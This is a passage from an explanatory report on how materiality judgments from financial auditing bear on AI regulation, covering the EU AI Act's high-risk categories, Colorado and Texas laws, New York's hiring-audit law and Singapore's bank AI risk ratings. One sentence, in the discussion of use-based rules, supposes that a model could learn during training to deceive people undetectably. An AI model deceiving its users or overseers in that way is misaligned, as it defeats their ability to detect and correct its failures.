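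Some disagreement about materiality is in good faith, because auditors have to guess what investors will find important. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Comparing Auditors' and Users' Materiality Judgments* (2023) calls this an unenviable task. The CFA Institute's *Materiality* reports that investors and other users of financial statements generally have lower thresholds than companies and auditors. Companies often complain that they have to publish too much, but 76% of respondents in the institute's surveys said they did not see obviously immaterial information in companies' disclosures.

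Honest disagreement cannot explain why so many mistakes favour the company. If auditors were only guessing, they would demand unnecessary corrections about as often as they waived necessary ones, but investors' lower materiality thresholds suggest that auditors lean towards waiving. Client pressure and vague standards probably matter more than honest disagreement, and they work together. Andersen needed its client's goodwill, and roll-forward and normalized earnings gave it respectable reasons to waive corrections.

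### What might improve judgment

The UK and the Netherlands require auditors to publish the thresholds they use. The PCAOB and the international standard setter considered requiring this and decided against it. Publication might have helped at Enron, because an analyst who saw a threshold of $55 million and a profit of $105 million could have asked why the threshold was more than half the profit. Ordinary investors may benefit less, since professional investors in the experiment slightly preferred a company whose auditor had a looser threshold. Publishing the errors that the auditor waived, with the reasons, would probably be more informative.

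Companies also have an audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the audit. Andersen warned Waste Management's committee several times. It reported the waived errors in March 1994, complained a year later that management had not kept to the plan, and in March 1996 gave the committee a schedule of the errors that the company had offset against its gain. The committee never received the signed Action Steps, and one of its members from 1993 was the company's former finance chief, who had come from Andersen. So a hospital board that receives a yearly list of known AI failures may do nothing about them, especially if its members include the executives who bought the tool.

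After Enron's collapse, Congress created the PCAOB to inspect accounting firms. Its inspectors can open an auditor's files, see the threshold and ask why the auditor waived an error. It is hard to say how much inspection has improved materiality judgments, because the studies described here do not compare audits with and without it. Choudhary and colleagues found a link between loose thresholds and later restatements in audits under the PCAOB's supervision, so inspection has not removed the problem. Nobody outside the firms could have looked for this link without the inspectors' data.

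The SEC also checks companies directly, and a 2002 law requires it to review every listed company at least once every three years. But it asked about only 4.2% of the immaterial corrections that Acito and colleagues found. The SEC was about half as likely to ask about corrections in quarterly reports as about those in annual reports, other things being equal.

The most specific remedy is a 2006 SEC bulletin that requires companies to apply both the roll-forward and the iron curtain method, and to correct the accounts if an error is material under either. Under this rule, Andersen's partners could not have chosen the roll-forward method alone for Waste Management. Some company lawyers complained that the rule led to expensive corrections of old errors that investors no longer cared about. The rule also works only on errors that somebody has measured, and Andersen left many of Waste Management's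 errors unmeasured.

### What an AI assessor would lack

Financial auditors make these mistakes even though they have detailed standards, public inspectors and decades of past cases. An assessor deciding whether an AI failure is material would have much less to work with.

The most obvious gap is in the standards. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) observe that many existing methods are too abstract to use and lack concrete standards to judge a system against. They offer interview questions, a rubric of good practice and a report template that borrows from business accounting. They tried these on a tool that labels business documents and another that helps a public agency allocate housing, and interviewed six experts. They call the results early evidence and say that longer and larger studies are still needed. An assessor can use such a rubric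 to decide what to examine, but would still have to decide how large a failure is acceptable for each tool.

Training and accreditation for AI auditors are at an early stage, and no public board inspects their work as the PCAOB inspects accounting firms. Without inspection, an assessor who gave in to a client would leave little evidence of it. At Waste Management, the SEC could reconstruct what happened because Andersen's staff had kept memos, signed lists and calculations, and the SEC had the power to obtain them. An AI assessor who recorded only "no material issues found" would leave a later investigator almost nothing to examine.

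The record of past errors may take longest to build. Acito and colleagues could study thousands of errors because companies had to disclose them, and could read the managers' reasoning because the SEC publishes its letters. Collections of AI incidents mostly cover harm that became public. They rarely include failures that a company noticed and decided to ignore, which an assessor would need to learn which failures companies consider immaterial and whether they are right. A regulator could start such a record by requiring deployers to write down each failure they dismiss, what they compared it with, and why they thought it did not matter. A few years later, researchers could check how many of those failures had recurred on a larger scale.

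## Laws that set duties by use

The EU and the US state of Colorado have both passed laws in which a company's duties depend on what its AI system is for. Auditors judge materiality case by case, but these lawmakers decided in advance which kinds of use matter. That leaves less room for bad judgment, though in both places the company is still the first to decide whether its system falls into one of those categories.

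### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its *intended purpose*, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the main guide to this test. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The annex names only specific uses within each area, such as ranking job applicants or pricing life insurance. A system can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

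Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients, so the hospital's tool from the earlier example is high-risk. The shoe advertisement is not on the list, although the Act's separate rules on labelling AI-generated content may apply to it. The number of people affected makes no difference, so a triage tool is high-risk whether it serves a small clinic or a whole country. In auditing terms, Annex III is a closed list of qualitative factors with no numerical threshold.

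A closed list is easy to check, but it omits some uses. The landlord who uses a model to choose which 40 tenants to evict would have no high-risk duties, because the entries on essential services cover credit scores, public benefits and some insurance but not private tenancies. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses.

The triage tool would stay on the list even if a nurse checked its rankings. The European Commission reasons that a human reviewer does not change what a system is for. The Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system rather than exempting systems that have it. Auditors similarly consider what could go wrong in an account before they consider the company's controls.

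### An exemption that providers claim for themselves

Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a provider can exempt a system from the high-risk rules even though its use is on the list. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by pointing out contradictions in a completed report.
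- It compares people's finished decisions with past patterns, for example to spot a teacher whose marking has become unusually harsh.
- It prepares for an assessment without assessing the case itself, for example by finding the relevant law for a benefits officer.

All four conditions are meant to cover systems that do not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. A provider whose system meets one condition does not have to show separately that the risk is low. But no system qualifies if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or performance at work.

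The European Commission decides whether software is exempt mostly by whether it makes evaluations. Software for visa officers can scan documents, file them under fixed headings and mark exact duplicates and still be exempt. It loses the exemption if it labels some documents "useful" and others "less useful", because the officer will probably read the useful ones first. The triage tool ranks patients by how ill they seem, so it could not qualify.

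"Material" means something different in Article 6(3) than it does in auditing. Auditors consider an error material if it is important enough to change a reader's decision, while Article 6(3) concerns how much the AI contributes to somebody else's decision. Legislators had already decided which uses were important when they wrote the Act's list. As a result, a tool that shortlists people for a week of temporary work gets the same classification as one that shortlists surgeons.

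The guidelines also count several systems as one if together they materially influence a decision, even if each would be exempt alone. A provider therefore can't gain an exemption by splitting a hiring tool into five harmless-looking modules. But the rule applies only within a single configuration, so it does not add up the effects of many deployers that share one model. Adding up effects of that kind was the harder problem for the group auditor.

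A provider that claims the exemption has to write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the reasons, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

Registration can miss systems that providers misclassify. A provider has to register a system only if it accepts that the system's use is on the list, whether or not it then claims an exemption. For example, the guidelines count software that targets advertisements for a specific vacancy as high-risk, but not software that promotes a company as a pleasant place to work. A provider that wrongly put its product in the second group would register nothing, so an inspector would have no entry to question.

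### When a general-purpose system becomes high-risk

A general-purpose assistant has no single purpose, so the provider's description of it matters a great deal. Under the European Commission's draft, an assistant counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out the uses in Annex III. One line in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's sales material shows the assistant ranking CVs. (The model underneath comes under separate rules, the strictest of which depend partly on the computation used to train it.)

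Providers therefore have a reason to rule out high-risk uses clearly and everywhere. If a customer then goes ahead with such a use, responsibility can move to the customer. Under Article 25, an organisation takes on a provider's duties if it does any of three things:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

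Suppose the hospital buys an office assistant whose provider has ruled out medical use. The hospital's IT team writes instructions for it to rank patients and connects it to the waiting-room screen. The hospital has changed the assistant's purpose, so it now has the same duties as a company selling triage software, including documenting how the system works and showing that it meets the Act's requirements.

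The hospital did not train the model and may know little about it. Article 25 requires the original provider to hand over the necessary information, unless that provider clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. So the hospital could have all of a provider's duties without any right to the original provider's documents. Most hospitals would probably do better to buy a finished product from a specialist company, which would then be the provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

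### The duties and the new dates

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs. Public bodies and some companies must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. A later investigator could examine the logs and documents, as investigators did with Andersen's files in the Waste Management case.

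None of this applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
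| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The EU gave late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as the main reasons. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

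Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that a system already on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if it is later substantially modified. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore buy a triage tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the rules applying. Providers often replace the model inside such a tool, so much will depend on whether that counts as a substantial modification.

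The amendment also narrows the product route. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people.

The guidelines are unfinished too. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.

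### Texas and the job advertisement

Rules based on use can apply very widely if lawmakers define the use loosely. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, illustrate this with Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025. The bill would have required a risk management plan and an impact assessment for AI that makes decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services and opportunities, such as banking, healthcare or a job. There have been proposals with the same basic framework in at least a dozen other states.

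Ball and Ramakrishnan object that the bill defined a decision too broadly, including all the small choices leading up to the final one. Their example is a small business that advertises a job on social media. The site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, which affects who can apply. The business might therefore have to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan just to post the job. They suggest the same could apply to an employer who uses a language model to help draft the job description.

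One detail of the example conflicts with the bill, which by Ball and Ramakrishnan's own account exempted companies that use AI if the US Small Business Administration classifies them as small businesses. The example works better with a chain of 300 supermarkets, which probably has lawyers who already deal with employment rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that a Texas court might have refused to read the bill so literally, though an employer could not have relied on that.

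The reading is plausible, because the European Commission reached a similar conclusion about the EU's law a year later. Its draft classifies as high-risk any system that chooses which social media users see a vacancy, because people who never see an advertisement can't apply. The draft makes exceptions for advertisements placed according to the content of a web page, and for targeting based on a real requirement of the job, such as a professional licence. The heavier duties would fall on the company that provides the targeting system, though the supermarket chain might still count as a deployer.

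The Commission also considered AI tools that write job descriptions. A tool is exempt if it only writes up the tasks and qualifications a recruiter supplies, but high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself, because a needless demand for a degree would exclude people before anyone had read their applications.

This distinction makes sense for specialised recruitment software but is awkward for general-purpose models. A manager who types "write an advert for a warehouse supervisor" into a chatbot lets the model choose the qualifications. If the chatbot's provider has ruled out recruitment uses, Article 25 could arguably turn the manager's employer into the provider of a high-risk system. The Commission may not intend this, and the final guidelines could prevent it. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry applies to the EU draft at least as much as to the Texas bill.

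They also expect broad rules to slow the adoption of AI, though they don't estimate by how much. A company that has to write an assessment for each use will tend to leave decisions about using AI to senior managers, but new technologies usually spread best when many people can experiment. They say assessments might still be reasonable for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans or an insurer that uses it to decide on claims.

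The disagreement is therefore mostly about where to draw the line, which auditors do with a numerical threshold. An employer that posts two vacancies a year can do little harm through an advertising algorithm compared with the social media company that uses it to place two million job advertisements. A rule could exempt the employer and cover the social media company, but neither "material impact" nor Annex III distinguishes them by size.

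### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad AI law in the United States in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have regulated "high-risk" systems and required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination by algorithms. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and, according to *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin, 2026), the requirement to carry out impact assessments.

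As of early December 2026, the new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date.

The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. A company that uses AI in such a decision must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company has to explain it in plain language, including the AI's role. The person can ask the company to correct wrong data and have a human review the decision. Small companies and non-profits have the same duties as large companies.

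Only the state can enforce the law. Until 2030, companies have 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*).

All these duties depend on whether the AI "materially influences" the decision. Under the test, as Mayer Brown (2026) summarises it, the AI's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. Despite the word "materially", this is a low bar. It is closer to the auditor's clearly trivial threshold, below which auditors do not record errors, than to overall materiality.

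Outsiders can rarely tell how much a tool influenced a decision-maker, so under its draft rules of October 2026, the state presumes material influence if the output concerned the person affected, the decision-maker looked at it, and the decision agreed with it. A company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

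Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption every time. The objection is sound as a point about measurement. Suppose loan officers decide 1,000 applications before seeing the AI's recommendations, and their decisions match the AI's in 900. After seeing the recommendations, they change their minds in 5 of the other 100 cases. The tool changed 5 decisions, but the presumption would cover 905. If the officers had changed their minds in 95 of those 100 cases, the tool would have changed 19 times as many decisions, but the presumption would cover only about 10% more.

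The presumption is easier to defend as a rule about who must produce the evidence. A rejected applicant cannot find out what the loan officer was thinking, but the bank can run the experiment just described on a sample of its cases. The state could improve the rule by accepting such an experiment as a rebuttal for all similar decisions, so the bank would not have to defend each one.

Consumer groups, including EPIC, urged the state to strengthen its rules. Crenshaw wanted at least a year to comply. The attorney general's office has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

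California's rules start on the same day but set a much higher bar for coverage. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only if AI substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover an employer if a person who understands the tool's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The same human reviewer may help rebut the presumption in Colorado, but doesn't affect whether the tool's use is on the EU's list. California's approach gives employers a reason to hire good reviewers, but also a reason to hire people who approve whatever the tool recommends and call that a review.

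The table compares how the EU and Colorado would treat some uses. No court or regulator has ruled on these examples under Colorado's law, so the last column is inferred from that law's definitions.

| Use of AI | EU, under the draft guidelines | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Writing copy for a running shoe | Not high-risk | Not covered |
| Ranking emergency patients | High-risk | Probably covered |
| Choosing which users see a vacancy | Usually high-risk | Unclear |
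| Writing a job description from a recruiter's list of qualifications | Exempt | Not covered |
| Writing a job description and choosing the qualifications | High-risk | Probably not covered |
| Choosing which tenants to evict | Not on the list | Probably covered |

Colorado's new law covers only technology that processes personal data to help make a decision about an individual, so it does not cover writing a job description, which is not about any particular applicant. Targeted advertising does use personal data, so a court would have to decide whether showing someone a vacancy is a decision about that person's access to work. If it is, the employer would have to give notices and explanations but would not have to write an impact assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism is therefore much weaker against this law, although the law does not exempt small businesses.

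### The case for rules based on use

Rules like these attach duties to particular uses, where the consequences are visible, so an advertising agency doesn't have to pay for the level of testing a hospital needs. A list of covered uses is also more predictable than the open-ended materiality test in the SEC's 1999 bulletin, because most companies can look up whether their use is on it.

Laws that set duties by use also give the people affected information they can act on. An applicant wrongly rejected for a flat by an AI tool may not know that a tool was involved, or that it used another person's criminal record. Colorado's law requires the landlord to explain the tool's role and lets the applicant ask for the record to be corrected, neither of which disclosure to investors would do.

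The European Commission defends the inclusion of recruitment on similar grounds. Employers know far more than applicants about the job and the labour market, and decisions at this stage can shape a whole career. Early steps in hiring can also do harm that nobody notices. If an algorithm shows a vacancy mostly to men under 40, a woman of 55 may never see it and so has no rejection to challenge. This is a good reason to regulate the targeting system, even if requiring an impact assessment from every employer would be excessive.

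Ball and Ramakrishnan's more basic objection is that some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. For example, a model might learn during training to deceive people, and a hospital could hardly be expected to detect that. Rules based on use are poorly suited to such risks, which is a reason to add other rules while still regulating the triage tool.

It is too early to say whether the new laws reduce harm, because the main duties have not taken effect in either place. New York City has had a narrower law for longer, with discouraging results.

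### When companies decide whether a rule applies

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked for these audits and notices on employers' websites and found that most of the employers it checked had posted neither.

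The researchers could not say how many of these employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the employer decides whether it does. A missing audit might mean that the employer uses no such tool, uses one but considers it too minor to count, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true.

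Employers have an incentive to decide that the law doesn't cover a tool, because an audit costs money and a bad result could be used in a discrimination lawsuit. Nearly all the published audits reported results that pass a common rule of thumb for hiring discrimination. The tools may be mostly fair, but employers with worse results may also have concluded that the law did not apply to them. The managers who had to classify their own accounting errors had a similar incentive, and they often called large errors immaterial.

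Companies can also be unsure whether a system is high-risk without trying to avoid any duties. In 2023, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, reviewed a sample of real AI systems under the EU's proposed rules and could not clearly classify a large share of them. The study came before the final Act and the Commission's guidelines. These should settle some of the unclear cases, though the warehouse supervisor's advertisement suggests that they will also create a few new ones.

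Clearer definitions would help employers who are honestly confused, but they would not help an inspector who finds no disclosure. A simple remedy would be to require every employer above a certain size to report briefly whether it uses a covered tool and, if it uses a tool that it thinks is not covered, to explain why. Failing to file would then itself be a violation. The EU database partly meets this need, but only for providers that admit their system's use is on the list.

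An inspector could check the negative answers by sampling, as an auditor does. Suppose 20,000 employers say that the law does not apply to them. If the inspector investigates 300 of them at random and finds that all were right, then by the formula for clean tests the share of wrong answers is probably below 1%. Even a small agency could manage 300 checks, and they would also give the other 19,700 employers a reason to be careful.

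### Oversight that loosens with evidence

The EU's high-risk duties mostly apply in full or not at all. A regulator could instead loosen its oversight gradually. Suppose it lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and a physician's role shrinks in three stages:

| Patients | What the physician does |
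|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

This design first limits the possible harm by allowing only mild treatments, then reduces the checking as experience builds up. Auditors take much the same approach with new clients.

Each stage provides only modest evidence. If the physician finds no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the rate of such mistakes is probably below 3%. After 500 with none, it is probably below 0.6%. That may be low enough for prescribing acne cream, but it is far above the 0.01% that the hospital in the earlier example wanted for triage. The hospital would also reach its 500th patient in two and a half days, so a triage tool would need far longer stages.

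Averages can also hide gaps in the evidence about small groups of patients. Some acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy, and the first 100 patients may include only one or two who are pregnant. A regulator could keep requiring the physician's approval for pregnant patients until there had been enough of them, and relax the requirement for everyone else.

These stages depend only on the number of patients. The regulator should probably add a limit on errors, so that oversight does not decrease after the first 100 patients if the model made too many errors with them. The count should also restart when the company replaces the model, because the old model's performance is weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

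The weekly sample is a weak safeguard against small increases in the error rate. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 10%, the physician has an 88% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. If the update raises it to 1%, the chance is only 18%, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 15 weeks.

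## How banks rate each AI use by materiality

The EU's AI Act sets fixed categories in law, whereas some financial regulators ask each institution to grade its own AI. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines for all financial institutions. Each institution lists its AI uses, rates how much each one matters, and applies heavier controls to those rated higher. The guidelines cover every form of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes generative AI and agents. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need extra guidance.

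Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it judges how risky an institution is.

### From the draft to the final guidelines

MAS published a draft in November 2025. It proposed that institutions rate each use on three dimensions, before and after controls:

- **Impact:** how much harm a failure could do to the institution, its customers or others.
- **Complexity:** how hard the AI is to understand and predict.
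- **Reliance:** how much the institution depends on the AI, and how much the AI does without a person.

Under the draft, an institution whose overall AI risk was material would also have to set up a committee from several departments to oversee that risk. MAS asked for comments on how to measure overall risk. This is harder than adding up accounting errors because a bank with 300 low-rated uses and two high-rated ones, for example, has no obvious total to compare with a threshold.

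The clearest change in the final version is the timetable. MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that institutions now have until October 2027 to meet the first part of the guidelines and until October 2028 to meet the rest. The first part covers oversight and systems for managing risk, and the second covers controls over the AI itself and the skills and technology needed to run it. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for about 150 banks, asset managers and other firms in Asia, had asked MAS to consider more time or a phased start.

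The draft grouped the list of uses and the ratings with the risk management systems. If that is still so, a bank will have to rate its lending software by October 2027, but MAS will not expect the full controls on it for another year. MAS's older guidelines on technology risk and outsourcing apply in the meantime.

### Where the ratings came from

Banks were rating their models long before generative AI. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risk that a model is wrong or that someone uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. Under the guidance, banks should test a model more rigorously if it is material or complex. The people who test it should be independent of its developers and have enough expertise and authority to get it changed.

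SR 11-7 defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A language model that estimates a borrower's chance of default fits this definition, but one that writes up a meeting probably does not. The OCC's newer guidance excludes AI agents.

The UK's guidance, SS1/23, has applied since May 2024 to banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it can cover software that writes text. Canada's E-23 takes effect in May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions. Its scope explicitly includes AI and machine learning and is broad enough to cover generative AI.

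The older guidance assumes a bank can treat each model as a tool for a fairly specific job. A general-purpose model may have hundreds of uses in the same bank, so it matters whether the bank rates the model or each use. With a single rating for the model, the bank would have to either put every use through the checks meant for the riskiest one or check the riskiest one too lightly. ASIFMA complained that MAS's draft used "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably.

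### One model, two ratings

Suppose a bank buys access to one general-purpose model and uses it both to summarise notes from client meetings and to decide whether to lend small businesses up to $50,000. For the loans, the model reads each application and the bank's software automatically sends an acceptance or refusal.

The bank may first have to decide whether the notes tool needs a rating. The draft largely left out AI that was not integrated into a business process, such as AI used to summarise research papers. If employees paste their own notes into a chatbot to save time, basic rules on acceptable use might be enough, although ASIFMA pointed out that a footnote seemed to require more. In this example, the summaries go into the client's file, where colleagues rely on them, so the bank rates the tool.

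For each use, the bank records the model and its version, the task, the data involved, the people affected, who checks the output, and what would happen if the model stopped working. It scores each of the three dimensions from 1 to 3 and adds the scores. A total of 3 or 4 means low materiality, 5 to 7 medium, and 8 or 9 high. The scores, bands and controls below are illustrative and do not come from MAS.

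| | Summarising meeting notes | Deciding small-business loans |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 1: a colleague may be misinformed | 3: a sound business may fail without credit |
| Complexity | 3: nobody can trace how the model reaches its output | 3: same model |
| Reliance | 2: the summary goes straight into the file | 3: the decision goes straight to the applicant |
| **Rating before controls** | **6, medium** | **9, high** |
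| Main controls | The employee who attended corrects the summary; a manager checks a few each month | Independent testing before launch; checks for unfair treatment; a loan officer reviews every refusal; applicants can appeal; staff can switch the model off |
| **Rating after controls** | **5, medium** (reliance falls to 1) | **8, high** (reliance falls to 2) |

A handbook that MAS developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms, published in March 2026, has further controls for each use. According to the summary in Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*, before putting a use into service, an institution should plan how to monitor it and what to do if it fails. It should also record later changes so that someone can review them. If the notes tool fails, employees can write their own summaries. For loans, the bank needs people who can take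 over. If the model handles 50 applications a day and an officer can handle ten, the bank needs five trained officers available whenever it switches the model off. If the bank lets those officers go, it relies more on the model, even though the software is the same.

The bank should use the rating before controls to decide which controls it needs, and the rating after controls to help decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it used the second rating for both purposes, its reasoning could become circular. An officer's review would lower the rating, and the bank could then treat the lower rating as evidence that the review is unnecessary.

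The bank should also test the officers' review before changing the reliance score because of it. It could mix 50 invented applications that the model has wrongly refused into the officers' normal work. Suppose the officers overturn only 20 of these refusals. If the model wrongly refuses 30 real applicants, about 18 will probably still be refused after review. In that case, the bank should arguably leave the reliance score at 3.

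Real lending data won't reveal most of these mistakes. The bank can see when a borrower fails to repay, but it rarely learns whether a business it refused would have repaid. So its records will show errors that cost the bank money much more clearly than errors that hurt applicants.

### Should complexity affect the rating?

Most of ASIFMA's members thought complexity should not be a main part of the rating. They argued that a simple model can do a lot of harm to clients while a complex internal tool does very little. MAS's draft also treated all AI agents as complex, and ASIFMA objected that this makes complexity less useful for telling one agent from another. ASIFMA wanted impact and reliance to determine the rating, with the technology as a secondary factor.

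For example, suppose the bank replaces the language model in its lending software with a scorecard, which awards points for things like years in business and unpaid debts. The software decides the same loans with as little human involvement as before, so impact and reliance stay at 3. But complexity falls to 1, which makes the total 7.

| Use, before controls | With complexity | Impact and reliance only |
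|---|---|---|
| Language model summarises notes | 6, medium | 3, low |
| Scorecard decides loans | 7, medium | 6, high |
| Language model decides loans | 9, high | 6, high |

In the right-hand column, totals of 2 or 3 are low, 4 is medium, and 5 or 6 are high. With complexity included, a tool that refuses people credit gets the same rating as one that summarises meetings. When two uses share a model, complexity usually adds the same amount to both totals, so it does little to distinguish them.

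But a bank shouldn't ignore complexity. An employee can read the scorecard and notice that it gives too many points for owning property. To find a similar bias in the language model, the bank would have to compare the model's decisions on many applications. The model may also fail on unusual applications that nobody thought to test.

Auditors decide separately how large an error must be to matter to readers and how much evidence to collect. A complex account is more likely to contain an error, so the auditor collects more evidence, but the size of error that matters stays the same. A bank could likewise use impact and reliance to decide how much failure it can accept, and complexity to decide what tests it needs to show that the failure rate is low enough. The scorecard and the language model would then have to meet the same standard, but the bank would have to do more work to show that the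 language model met it.

ASIFMA also noted that regulators were tending to give complexity less weight. The OCC's newer guidance fits this trend, since it bases materiality on purpose and exposure, but the UK still uses complexity in its ratings. ASIFMA's members would also save money if fewer of their tools counted as high-risk, though the scorecard example shows that dropping complexity can raise a rating.

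MAS responded in general terms when it issued the final guidelines. According to Tan, MAS said respondents had expressed "strong support" for a principles-based approach proportionate to risk. MAS also left institutions to work out how best to meet its expectations, given the nature and scale of their AI use. The disagreement over complexity therefore remains largely unresolved, although a bank could use this flexibility to argue for giving complexity less weight.

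### Answering for a model the bank cannot inspect

Few banks train their own general-purpose models, and a provider may tell them little about the training data or known flaws. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions will still have to answer for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that other companies develop or operate.

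ASIFMA argued that providers should remain accountable for whatever they control. It suggested that banks rely on providers' certificates and formal assurances, and that MAS discuss with the industry how to divide responsibility. This would make the company that can fix a flaw responsible for fixing it. But a rejected applicant deals with the bank and may not know who made the model. Holding the bank accountable also gives it a reason to demand information from the provider or choose another one, though a small bank may have little bargaining power.

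In the draft, MAS expected institutions to make up for poor disclosure by testing third-party AI themselves. ASIFMA asked what would count as inadequate disclosure and how this would work for commercial models. Testing can show how often the lending tool makes certain mistakes without showing how the provider trained it. It is a weaker substitute for disclosure about rare failures, because the bank may not know what to test for.

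Providers can also change a model without telling the bank. To detect this, the bank could run the same 200 old applications through the lending tool every night and compare the answers. If an update changed the decision in 2% of such cases, the bank would have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one change on the first night. Language models can give different answers to the same question even without an update, so the bank would first need to measure how often that happens. The test also can't show whether the new decisions are better or worse.

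Suppliers' own use of AI is even more difficult. ASIFMA worried that the draft would cover almost every company that serves a bank, because most will soon use AI somewhere. It wanted MAS to concentrate on AI that a bank buys directly. That would sensibly exclude the bank's caterer, but might also exclude a property valuer who uses AI to estimate what a borrower's premises are worth. A bad valuation could lead the bank to refuse a good loan or make a bad one.

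MAS's existing outsourcing rules offer a better way to decide which suppliers need oversight. They require a bank to assess how much damage it would suffer if a supplier failed, whatever technology the supplier uses. The valuer would get a high rating and the caterer a low one. ASIFMA itself recommended using these rules to avoid a second, overlapping assessment.

### Who checks the ratings

The staff who want to use a tool usually know the most about it, but they also benefit from a low rating, which means less testing and an earlier launch. The draft therefore made a control function, a department that checks the work of others, responsible for the process of identifying AI. It also provided for independent reviews of AI after launch, and MAS, as supervisor, can question the bank's decisions.

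ASIFMA wanted MAS to confirm that these independent parties could be teams inside the bank. Internal reviewers understand the bank's data and can start work quickly, but they work for the same bank as the people who want the tool. Their independence will depend on whether they can stop a launch and who decides their pay. Outside reviewers have a similar but weaker conflict of interest, because the bank pays their fees, as Waste Management paid Andersen's.

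The list of uses makes the ratings easier to challenge, as long as it includes the low-rated ones. An inspector could pick 30 low-rated uses and ask to see the reasons for their ratings. ASIFMA warned that a full record of every use would be an enormous burden, and proposed recording only a few details for low-risk uses. That seems a fair compromise if one of those details is the reason for the rating.

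The inspector would also need to find uses missing from the list. Bills from AI providers and records of which websites employees visit would be good places to look.

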